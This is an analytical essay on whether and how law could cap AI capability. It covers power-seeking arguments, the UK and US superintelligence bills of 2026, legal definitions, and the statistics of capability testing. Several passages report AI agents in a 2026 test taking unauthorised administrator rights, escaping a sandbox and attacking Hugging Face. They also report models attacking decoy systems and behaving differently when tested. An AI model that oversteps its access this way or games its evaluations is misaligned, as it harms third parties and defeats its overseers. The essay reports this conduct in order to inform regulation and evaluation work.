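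Defenders of convergence have weakened their claims somewhat but not abandoned them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a related objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that random desires bias an agent towards some choices but guarantee none. It replies that one can work out the direction of the incentive without assuming anything about how goals are distributed, but accepts that an incentive of unknown strength is not a prediction. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

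Tarsney's exception helps the case for a ceiling on capabilities, because a system that couldn't win has little reason to try, and its chance of winning depends largely on its capability. But even an agent certain to win would need goals that made winning attractive, and the theorems don't show that it would have them.

### Agency

Bengio and colleagues accept most of the premises but think the danger lies in agency, the ability to act in the world in pursuit of goals. They say agency depends on a system's intelligence, its directedness towards goals, and the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but can do almost nothing. They reason that if intelligence without agency is safe, developers should try to build it.

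They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate how probable an answer is. A medical researcher could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour and use the estimates to choose the next experiment. Developers could also use the system to check an ordinary AI agent, blocking any action it judged too likely to cause harm. Even a system that only makes forecasts can influence the world, for example if a published election forecast changes how people vote. To prevent this, operators could ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist.

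In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned the need for a single all-purpose agent. He described advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops. A company could have superhuman translation, engineering and programming without owning any system that has goals of its own. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly capable but narrow, and it doesn't act on its own. Aguirre would allow systems like that but stop developers from building ones that combine high levels of all three properties.

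The main difficulty is that someone could turn a capable non-agent into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a person who asks the system what to do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. A short program can do the asking and reporting. The system already has the part that is hard to build, which is knowledge of how the world works.

The danger from a predictor depends heavily on how cheaply it can be turned into an agent, and the evidence from language models is mixed. In 2023 hobbyists ran models in loops of this kind at almost no cost, but the resulting agents were clumsy and often got stuck. Developers got more reliable agents partly by training models further on long tasks, which costs more, but far less than training a model from scratch. A better predictor should need less of this extra training. A Scientist AI would therefore be safe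 only while its owners controlled who could question it and what they could ask. Bengio and colleagues accept this and call for security measures and law as well as technical safeguards. They also expect competition to push companies towards more autonomous systems, so many companies would want to buy a converted one.

Some kinds of harm also do not require an AI system to have agency. A system that only answers questions could still tell a terrorist how to make a weapon, and the terrorist could then build and use it.

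Miotti's definition of superintelligence partly reflects this diagnosis. He wants to ban "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that no human can control. His ban would therefore apply to the combination that Aguirre fears, but a Scientist AI that surpassed every human scientist would remain legal.

### The power people hand over

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. A model that diagnosed tumours better than any doctor, for example, would change nothing in a hospital until the hospital let it order treatment. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, yet humans have become vastly more powerful because they have made tools and institutions. The distinction also changes how the gorilla problem looks. One human alone in a forest doesn't dominate a gorilla. Humans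 gained control of the forests through thousands of years of accumulated knowledge and organisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they don't think this requires drastic policies. They expect AI to transform society slowly. Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it, such as a code editor, and from people adopting those products. In fields where mistakes can kill people, he and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, which would give governments time to make society more resilient. According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, it follows from this view that safety laws aimed at human-level AI would be premature today.

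*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies, but allows that some of the pair's policies may be right anyway. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and that nobody has named a third kind of work for them if machines replace brains as well.

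The more damaging objection, for the question of a ceiling, is that AI systems can gain power without people handing it over. The agents at OpenAI found unnoticed flaws and used them to obtain administrator rights that nobody had given them. Bengio and colleagues add that a system might pay or persuade people to do what it couldn't do itself. When people do hand over power, they give more of it to systems that perform well, and a company may feel that it has to automate a decision because its rivals have. Capability and power are different, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but systems often acquire power through their capabilities.

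Their advice on defence holds despite this objection, because better isolation would at least have made the agents' escape harder without making the models any less intelligent.

### Is intelligence one thing?

People who argue for a ceiling treat intelligence as a quantity, like a car's speed. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees. In a 2017 essay, he argued that intelligence is always specific to a situation, and that a human brain achieves little without a body, other people and a culture to learn from. He also noted that the cleverest people seldom become the most powerful. In 2019, he proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how many it already has.

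Nathan Moore, a legal scholar, goes further in *Speed Limit* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2025) and doubts that AI is intelligent at all. He argues that the threat comes from the speed and number of a machine's calculations, because people cannot foresee how these will affect them.

Even if intelligence is a single quantity, it may become harder to increase. Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that doubling their ability doubles the pace of that research. If doubling the total amount of research ever done more than doubles their ability, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, producing the intelligence explosion Good described. If it less than doubles their ability, each doubling takes longer, and progress slows even though machines are doing the work.

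Thorstad argued in an earlier paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that the slower outcome is more likely, because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones. Computer chips are his main example. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping chips improving at their historical rate took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bottlenecks also slow progress, because even a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person has to wait for a factory to make its chips.

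These are serious objections to Good, but the five premises don't include an intelligence explosion. A machine could reach a dangerous level slowly and then stop improving. Yudkowsky thinks the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. If he is right, returns might run out only far above the human range. A machine also wouldn't have to be cleverer than the cleverest person to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues point out that many copies of a system can run at once and exchange information much faster than people can. But slow progress would weaken the case for an early ban, because governments could respond to dangerous abilities as they saw them appear.

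Chollet's doubt about a single scale of intelligence is harder to answer, and Bengio and colleagues partly share it. They think there may be no clear moment when general human-level AI arrives, because AI systems already exceed people at some tasks and lag behind at others. They expect risk to rise steadily as particular abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, improve.

### What the events of 2026 can settle

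In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents had autonomy, great skill at hacking and a route to the internet, so the incident can't show which of the three was the main danger. A much weaker model could hardly have found and used the flaws. The same model wouldn't have attacked anybody on its own if it had been answering a programmer's questions one at a time, and the agents might not have escaped a properly sealed sandbox.

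In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software of its commercial products could make such attacks far rarer. These experiments come closer to separating the causes. The models were no less intelligent, so at this level of ability the setting mattered a great deal. Supporters of a ceiling can reply that such instructions may fail with a system clever enough to evade them, and nobody can test that on a system that doesn't exist yet.

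The incident also modestly supports convergence. While pursuing a good score, the agents gathered credentials and administrator rights, much as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. But they sought only a few days' access to servers for the sake of a test, and Thorstad doubts that this kind of limited power-seeking would extend to seeking permanent power over humanity.

Good's first step has also become less speculative, since by 2026 leading developers were using their own models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. But a developer that reports how much of its work AI does is measuring research effort, and the dispute over returns is about how much progress that effort produces. The work left to people also limits how much partial automation can speed up research. If AI did half the work instantly while people did the other half at their old pace, research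 would go twice as fast. With 90 per cent automated, it would go at most ten times as fast, and slower than that if experiments had to wait for chips.

The evidence for an explosion would be better if equal gains in ability came at shorter and shorter intervals while the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Even that wouldn't show that the resulting systems had dangerous goals. If many limited programs automated the research, each doing one step, they would be much like the services Drexler described.

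### What each diagnosis would regulate

If the danger comes from the power people give AI systems, a government should regulate deployment. It could decide which systems may control a power station or move large sums of money, and require a human to approve certain decisions. It would not need to limit the intelligence of a model that no one had connected to anything important. This approach is close to use-based regulation, but the rules would also have to cover a developer's own laboratory, because the agents of July 2026 got their access there.

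Those who think intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities should prefer rules on narrow skills. A regulator would test for hacking, for help with biological weapons and perhaps for persuasion, and set a limit for each. A model that exceeded the hacking limit might still be allowed to tutor children. Moore's suggestion that the law might prohibit certain algorithms is a similar approach, though he doesn't say which ones. Rules on narrow skills would miss any dangerous skill that nobody thought to test for.

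If the main danger is agency, a law could target autonomy by limiting how long a system may act without a person's approval, or by forbidding the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence that worries Aguirre. But a capable predictor is fairly easy to turn into an agent, so the law would also have to control access to predictors, at least the most capable ones. Regulating agents could therefore lead a government to monitor general capability as well.

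A ceiling on general capability is necessary only if high intelligence is dangerous in any form. Such a ceiling would prevent anyone from turning a superintelligent predictor into an agent, because no such predictor would exist. It would also forbid a sufficiently advanced Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues expect to become safer and more accurate as it gets more computing power.

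## Can a law define the capability it forbids?

To cap general capability, a legislature would have to describe the forbidden systems clearly enough for a company to know whether it was building one. Some critics think nobody can do this. Researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and a language model is a kind of statistical model. If the law can't distinguish intelligent programs from other statistical ones, the critics argue, then a licensing requirement for AI would cover all statistical models, and a bank would need a permit for its credit-scoring formula.

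Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, observed in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that definitions of AI usually refer to human abilities, because humans are the only beings everyone accepts as intelligent. People also change their minds about which abilities count. Many stopped treating skill at chess as a sign of intelligence after computers became good at it. Scherer's own working definition covered machines that do tasks that would require intelligence if a person did them, which leaves "intelligence" unexplained. He still favoured regulation, but he wanted a specialist agency to write and revise the legal definition.

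Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), doubt that there is a right definition of a robot. They think California's law on social media bots is so broad that it might cover a person with a smartphone, and that federal car safety standards risked excluding self-driving cars by assuming a human driver. They advise legislators to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning a law should forbid a kind of behaviour rather than a kind of thing. If a law has to identify robots, they would let courts decide case by case, or let regulators write definitions that expire quickly.

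In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett sets out requirements for legal definitions, including that they be precise and cover no more than the law's purpose requires. He finds that existing definitions of AI fail the most important requirements. He recommends that legislators drop the term "AI" and instead name the sources of risk, among which he lists capabilities. The scholarly criticism is therefore a strong objection to a law on "intelligence" but a much weaker one to a law on, say, the ability to break into computers.

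### Two formal definitions

The claim that intelligence has no exact definition is also false. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), after collecting dozens of informal definitions and looking for what they had in common. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and put it into mathematics:

Intelligence(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

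Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any situation a computer program could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a stock market. The environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so it measures the environment's complexity. The sum runs over every such environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

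Nobody can compute this score, because nobody can compute K in general. A tester could try to find the shortest program by running every program in order of length and checking which ones produce the environment. But some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. A short program that is still running after a year might be about to finish, or it might never stop. The tester can show that K is at most 500 by producing a 500-bit program, but usually can't prove that no shorter one exists. The score also covers infinitely many environments.

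Legg and Hutter's definition is coherent, but even an approximation of their measure would be unsuitable for legal use. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a contrived choice of language can bring almost any agent's score close to the maximum. In a trial, each side's expert would choose a language that helped their case. The weights would also seem strange to a legislator, because complex tasks barely affect the score. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^(−1000) to a score, which is a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros, and hacking a power station would add even less.

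*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human mental tests, to divide intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. These are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Testers break each ability into narrower ones, set tasks to measure those, and add up the results.

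GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored about 57. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't learn lasting facts from its conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can mislead, because a system with 90 per cent overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that would badly limit it in many jobs.

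A developer could stay below a legal threshold of, say, 95 per cent by leaving out one ability that its customers hardly missed. The score also doesn't measure danger. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI" separately from AGI, and a system could qualify as either with a poor score for hearing. Still, the test is less open to the charge of incoherence than the formula is, because it specifies which humans to compare the system with and which abilities to count. Anyone who disagrees can point to the item they would change.

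### How the American and British bills define superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in both countries introduced bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the bills to growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control. The bills define what they forbid in very different ways.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsor the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two tests, either of which would be enough. The first covered a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. The second covered systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining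 the American government. By the September press release, the sponsors had changed the first test to require that a system exceed human ability across most domains.

This seemingly small change raised the ceiling from about human level to somewhere above it. Suppose a regulator lists 100 cognitive tasks, and a model equals skilled people at 30, beats them at another 30 and does worse at the remaining 40. The early wording bans the model because it matches or exceeds humans on 60 tasks, which is surely a broad range. The September wording allows it because it exceeds them on only 30. The September wording would even allow a model that equalled skilled people at all 100 tasks, although its owner could run thousands of copies day and night. The early version would also have immediately raised the question of existing products, because the summary gave a new federal agency the job of supervising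 the destruction of superintelligence.

Sanders's office didn't describe the target consistently. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from the office that the bill would outlaw systems that "surpass human intelligence" or could overthrow governments, as well as systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". In the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which suggests that a developer could keep the model once they were gone. Sanders and Casar propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, so a developer would want to know whether the bill bans the whole model or only those abilities.

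The bill also pauses advanced AI development until the new agency has rules and a review process in place. The pause applies to systems trained on more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A company can check that figure more easily than it can count domains, but training compute is only a rough proxy for ability. A rival bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold for "advanced" AI at 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy can propose a rule with a different definition, which Congress would have to approve. S. 2938's definition of superintelligence mentions long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, so a system that only answered questions, like the proposed Scientist AI, would have a better chance of staying legal.

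The British bill defines superintelligence without comparing it to human intelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group's draft of the bill that Alex Sobel presented, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the country's security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition in the bill as introduced, which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* quotes, is almost identical. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this as defining superintelligence by its outcomes, but a system meets the definition if it is able to cause the damage, even if it hasn't done so.

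This makes the definition depend on the authorities as well as on the machine. A model that could paralyse the police this year might be unable to next year, after they had repaired their computers, and it would then stop being superintelligent in law. That is an odd way to define intelligence, but it suits a security law, which is meant to keep the authorities able to do their work. ControlAI also hasn't settled on one definition. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". Read literally, this requires all three, so a system that threatened only Britain might not qualify.

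The draft also restricts what it calls precursors, a word chemists use for the ingredients of a compound. Computing power is a precursor resource, and suppliers whom the Home Secretary designates would have to keep records of who uses it. Automated AI research is a "precursor accelerant", and anyone who intentionally carried it out would commit an offence. There are four precursor skills:

- attacking computer systems
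- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money
- developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons

Each capability counts only if the system can do it "independently", with little or no real human direction. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions that AI developers must take to avoid material improvements in these capabilities.

The precursor skills probably matter more than the definition of superintelligence. Under the draft, activity designed to facilitate superintelligence includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in one of the four skills, and an improvement is material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase. The draft doesn't set a safe level of skill, so it would come close to holding models at their current level in those skills. A person who deliberately went further could face life imprisonment, and a company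 could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Sobel presented his on 8 September 2026. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind.

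Sobel's bill depends on the little time Parliament leaves for private members' bills, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that very few of them become law. The Commons listed its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. MPs apparently never reached it, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first in the chamber on regulating advanced AI. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake obtained that debate through the Backbench Business Committee, and it wasn't a stage of Sobel's bill.

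In the United States, both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were in committee in November, according to Landes. The Democrats had just won control of both chambers, but the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance to settle the wording.

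### Four test cases

A chess engine beats every human player, but at only one task, so it meets neither version of the American comparison with humans, and it can't threaten the police. The same goes for the bank's credit-scoring formula. The critics are partly right about the draft British bill's definition of an "AI system", which covers any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify. That probably includes a spam filter that learns from its owner's deletions. The filter's maker could therefore come under the rules on precautions, although the draft requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, and the ban itself wouldn't apply.

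A current frontier model is much harder to classify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman is right, Astra matches humans across a broad range of tasks and the early American wording would have banned it. The early summary doesn't say whether the comparison is with an ordinary adult or with the best expert in each field. If it is with an ordinary adult, the case that the wording covers Astra would be strong even without Brockman's claim, since such models write code, translate and solve mathematical problems better than most people. Under the September wording, OpenAI's lawyers could argue about what a domain is and how many there are.

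The British definition probably leaves such a model out, because breaking into a company is far from making the army ineffective. The precursor rules are more likely to cover it, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone directing them, which is close to the draft's description of independent cyberattack capability. A laboratory in London that set out to train a successor with better attacking skills would commit an offence, even if those skills would benefit defenders. If the laboratory only wanted to find and repair software flaws, and the attacking skills improved as a side effect, the draft would presume a substantial risk. A prosecutor would still have to show that the laboratory had ignored the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer wouldn't have. The draft applies only if at least a substantial part of the work is done in Britain, so it wouldn't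 stop OpenAI from training the same model in America.

Suppose instead that a thousand modest agents cooperate. One writes persuasive emails, another tests stolen passwords and another moves money, and together they could do what none of them could do alone. Miotti's own definition of superintelligence mentions swarms, but ControlAI's draft refers to "a system". A court could probably still apply the draft to a group. In both countries, general rules of interpretation let a singular noun in a statute include the plural unless the context points the other way, and in ordinary English a group of connected programs can be a system. If one company built and ran the group, the law could treat that company as the developer. If the agents had different owners and met on a public message board, nobody would have developed the group or intentionally operated it, so the definition might cover the system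 but leave nobody to prosecute. A compute threshold would also fail to cover the group, since each model might have taken far less than 10^25 operations to train, and running more copies requires no further training.

Another model might be harmless as a program that answers questions but dangerous once someone gives it internet access and a way to run code. The early American summary covered this case by including a system that can "easily be modified" to show the forbidden abilities. It didn't specify who must find the modification easy, or how much they may spend. Britain's Firearms Act 1982 addresses the same problem for imitation guns. An imitation counts as readily convertible into a real gun if a person without special skill could convert it using tools people commonly use for work on their own homes. A similar rule for AI could cover any system to which a competent programmer could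 add the missing parts within a week using freely available software.

ControlAI's draft deals with added tools more directly, at least for the precursor skills. It still treats a system as acting independently if a person only gives it resources or access, or carries out its instructions. The draft's definition of superintelligence has no such provision, so a developer could argue that the model it released wasn't dangerous and that the customer who connected the tools had created a new system.

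### A ban based on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, addresses a similar difficulty with substances that are both useful and deadly. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The Convention treats every toxic chemical and its precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, allows legitimate uses of chlorine and also covers newly invented poisons, which a fixed list would miss.

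The Convention contains lists of chemicals, but they determine what states must declare to inspectors, not what counts as a chemical weapon. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on any of the lists, but the Convention already prohibited it because of its purpose. The member states added Novichok agents to the strictest list the following year.

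An AI version might let people develop systems only for permitted purposes, and require the systems' abilities to be consistent with those purposes. This would have two advantages: nobody would have to define intelligence, and the law would cover dangerous abilities that lawmakers hadn't thought of. A company could legally develop a tool for finding software flaws if it meant to repair them, but a criminal group couldn't develop the same tool to exploit them.

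But the criterion depends on what people intend, and supporters of a ceiling mainly fear what a system might do regardless of anyone's intentions. In July, OpenAI's purpose was to measure its models' abilities, which any sensible list of purposes would permit, but its agents still attacked Hugging Face. Almost every developer of a superintelligent system would have a peaceful purpose and would probably be sincere about it. For this reason, under ControlAI's draft, an intention to produce benefits is no defence to deliberate development.

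The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of quantity doesn't work well for AI models either. Inspectors can infer a purpose from how much nerve agent they find, because a few grams are consistent with testing gas masks and a warehouse full isn't. Counting copies of a model wouldn't reveal its purpose, because its owner can make more in minutes, and a general-purpose model's most dangerous abilities are consistent with some legitimate use.

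A purpose test would work better for narrow systems. If a company that claimed to make school software was training its model to break into banks, an inspector could reasonably ask why. Most companies would also find it difficult to justify training a model specifically to design nerve agents. The test could therefore support rules on particular skills, but it is a poor basis for a ban on superintelligence.

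The British draft uses purpose in another way. Its main offence covers activities "designed to develop" superintelligence, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that such a system existed. They could rely on plans, budgets and public statements. Purpose would be easy to show for some companies. Meta has named a division Superintelligence Labs, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024. After a ban, though, companies would choose their words more carefully.

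### How vague can a criminal law be?

Courts accept a good deal of vagueness, even when the penalties are severe. In England, a doctor whose negligence kills a patient can go to prison for manslaughter if a jury decides that the negligence was "gross". Two doctors argued that this test was too uncertain, but the Court of Appeal rejected their argument in *R v Misra* in 2004. The maximum sentence for manslaughter is life imprisonment, the same as for the main offences in ControlAI's draft.

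Firearms law is an even closer parallel, since it defines a weapon by what it can do. The Firearms Act 1968 covers any "lethal barrelled weapon" that can discharge a missile, but for almost fifty years Parliament left "lethal" undefined. Courts decided case by case whether a weapon, often an air gun, was lethal. In 2017 Parliament set the threshold at a muzzle energy of more than one joule. The earlier law was vague, but people could still obey it because nearly everyone knew that it covered a rifle and not a water pistol.

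American courts are stricter, because they can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids or that invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. The clause required judges to imagine the ordinary way of committing a crime and estimate how risky that was. The Court said it didn't generally object to laws that apply such a standard to what a defendant actually did.

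That distinction suggests that the most vulnerable part of the Sanders and Casar bill is the part about whether a model could overthrow the government. To decide that, a judge would have to imagine a coup that nobody has attempted. If the judge has a model's results on a hundred tasks, comparing them with human results is a question about a real system. The comparison with humans has gaps too, but the sponsors could fix them by naming the group of people, the list of domains and the tests, much as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

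People design around precise definitions. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an attachment that lets a rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun by bumping the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a rifle with a bump stock isn't a machine gun, because the trigger still functions once for each shot. Similarly, an AI developer that knew the exact list of 100 tasks could train its model to do badly at a few of them.

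The Home Office minister Lord Hanson gave much the same reason for broad drafting when Britain's House of Lords debated chatbots that give advice on terrorism. He defended wide powers for the government because there is "no stable technological line" between one kind of chatbot and another, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Baroness Kidron, who had proposed her own amendment, replied that his amendment was "limitless in wording but uncertain in application", and she objected to giving one minister so much power.

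A common compromise, which Scherer suggested, is for the legislature to set the principle and a regulator to fill in the tests. The Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade proposed a similar division in November 2026. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, using technical evidence from the AI Security Institute, and a separate regulator would enforce their decisions. The committee listed the lack of definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham calls for countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. That principle would also need tests, because it is no more precise than anything in Sobel's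 bill.

Vagueness therefore doesn't rule out capability-based law, and most of these proposals are vague only in the way laws ordinarily are. Vagueness matters most under a ceiling, because an unsure developer has to give up the model or risk prison, and the models closest to the limit would be the most valuable. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting the ceiling well above existing systems, or by letting developers ask for a binding ruling before they start training. The British draft's rule on precursor skills has a different fault, which is that it could forbid much ordinary work that has little to do with superintelligence. A developer could usually tell that its next model would be better at attacking computers, but so would nearly every improved programming assistant.

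## Can a regulator measure what a system is able to do?

A legal limit on a model's ability to attack computers works only if somebody can find out which models exceed it. The obvious method is to give a model some attacks to carry out and count how many it completes. If it breaks into a well-defended test server, the regulator knows it has that ability, but the regulator learns much less from a failure, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. A test therefore usually gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

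Using more test items helps measure what a model can do, but only up to a point. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a model can fail a single item because the wording was ambiguous or the marking program misread its answer, so researchers should look for consistent results across many similar items. This helps with accidental errors, but not with a mistake that the testers repeat on every item, such as withholding a tool the model needs.

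### What it means to have an ability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin gets one vase right, he may have guessed. If he gets a hundred wrong in a dark room, he may still have the skill, because bad light affects his performance, not his knowledge. Even a hundred right answers might mislead, since Kevin could have memorised those particular vases or be picking out the shabby ones, which happen to be the forgeries.

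Harding and Sharadin adapt an idea that philosophers have applied to human abilities since the early twentieth century. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model "tries" in this sense when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't assume that the model has intentions. They propose checking this by changing the prompt. Suppose a model gives 57 as the sum of 23 and 34. If it is really adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". A model following an instruction to reply "57" to everything would fail the first check.

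Under their full definition, a model has an ability if there is at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a set of tools, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. Failure therefore proves little, because to show that the ability is missing, a tester would have to rule out every set of conditions, including prompts nobody has thought of yet.

Harding and Sharadin's method would discard a model's refusal to write attack code rather than count it as evidence of inability, because a model that refuses hasn't tried. OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it switched off its filters for the July cyber tests.

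A high score can also mislead. Harding and Sharadin report that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions that researchers were using to test its reasoning about cause and effect. An older language model, BERT, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, partly by answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples that defeated this shortcut. A high score is a lower bound on an ability only if the testers have ruled out memorisation and shortcuts. For some dangers, though, it hardly matters how the model succeeds. A model that recites a working recipe for a nerve agent from its training data is as useful to a poisoner as one that works the recipe out.

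### A hundred failures in a row

Suppose testers give a model 100 attempts at a break-in and it fails every time. Let p be its true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The testers can then ask how high p could be before a clean record became surprising, for example less than 5 per cent likely. They have to solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

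Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a system fails a task in all 100 test runs, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3 per cent. If users later made 30,000 attempts at the same kind of task, the test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to about 900 successes. To bring the bound down to one success in 30,000 attempts, the testers would need 90,000 runs without a success, and a single run of a long cyber task can take hours.

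A low success rate can also be dangerous, because an attacker can usually see at once whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. At 3 per cent per attempt, 100 attempts give about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Harding and Sharadin make the related point that the reliability required depends on the ability. Nobody would employ a programmer whose code worked 3 per cent of the time, but a key that opened 3 per cent of the doors in a city would be useful to a burglar.

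If a model fails a task 100 times with a certain prompt and no internet access, testers can put an upper limit on its success rate only under those conditions. Another 10,000 failures would make that limit much lower, but testers would still have no limit on what the model could do with a better prompt. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently than they do elsewhere.

The same arithmetic applies to propensities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trial based on the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left decoy systems nearby to see whether they would attack those instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. That is an improvement, but the upper limit on Astra's true rate depends on the number of tests. If Astra never targeted the decoys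 in 50 tests, its true rate could still be up to about 6 per cent, and after 1,000 such tests it could be up to 0.3 per cent.

### The same model, different scores

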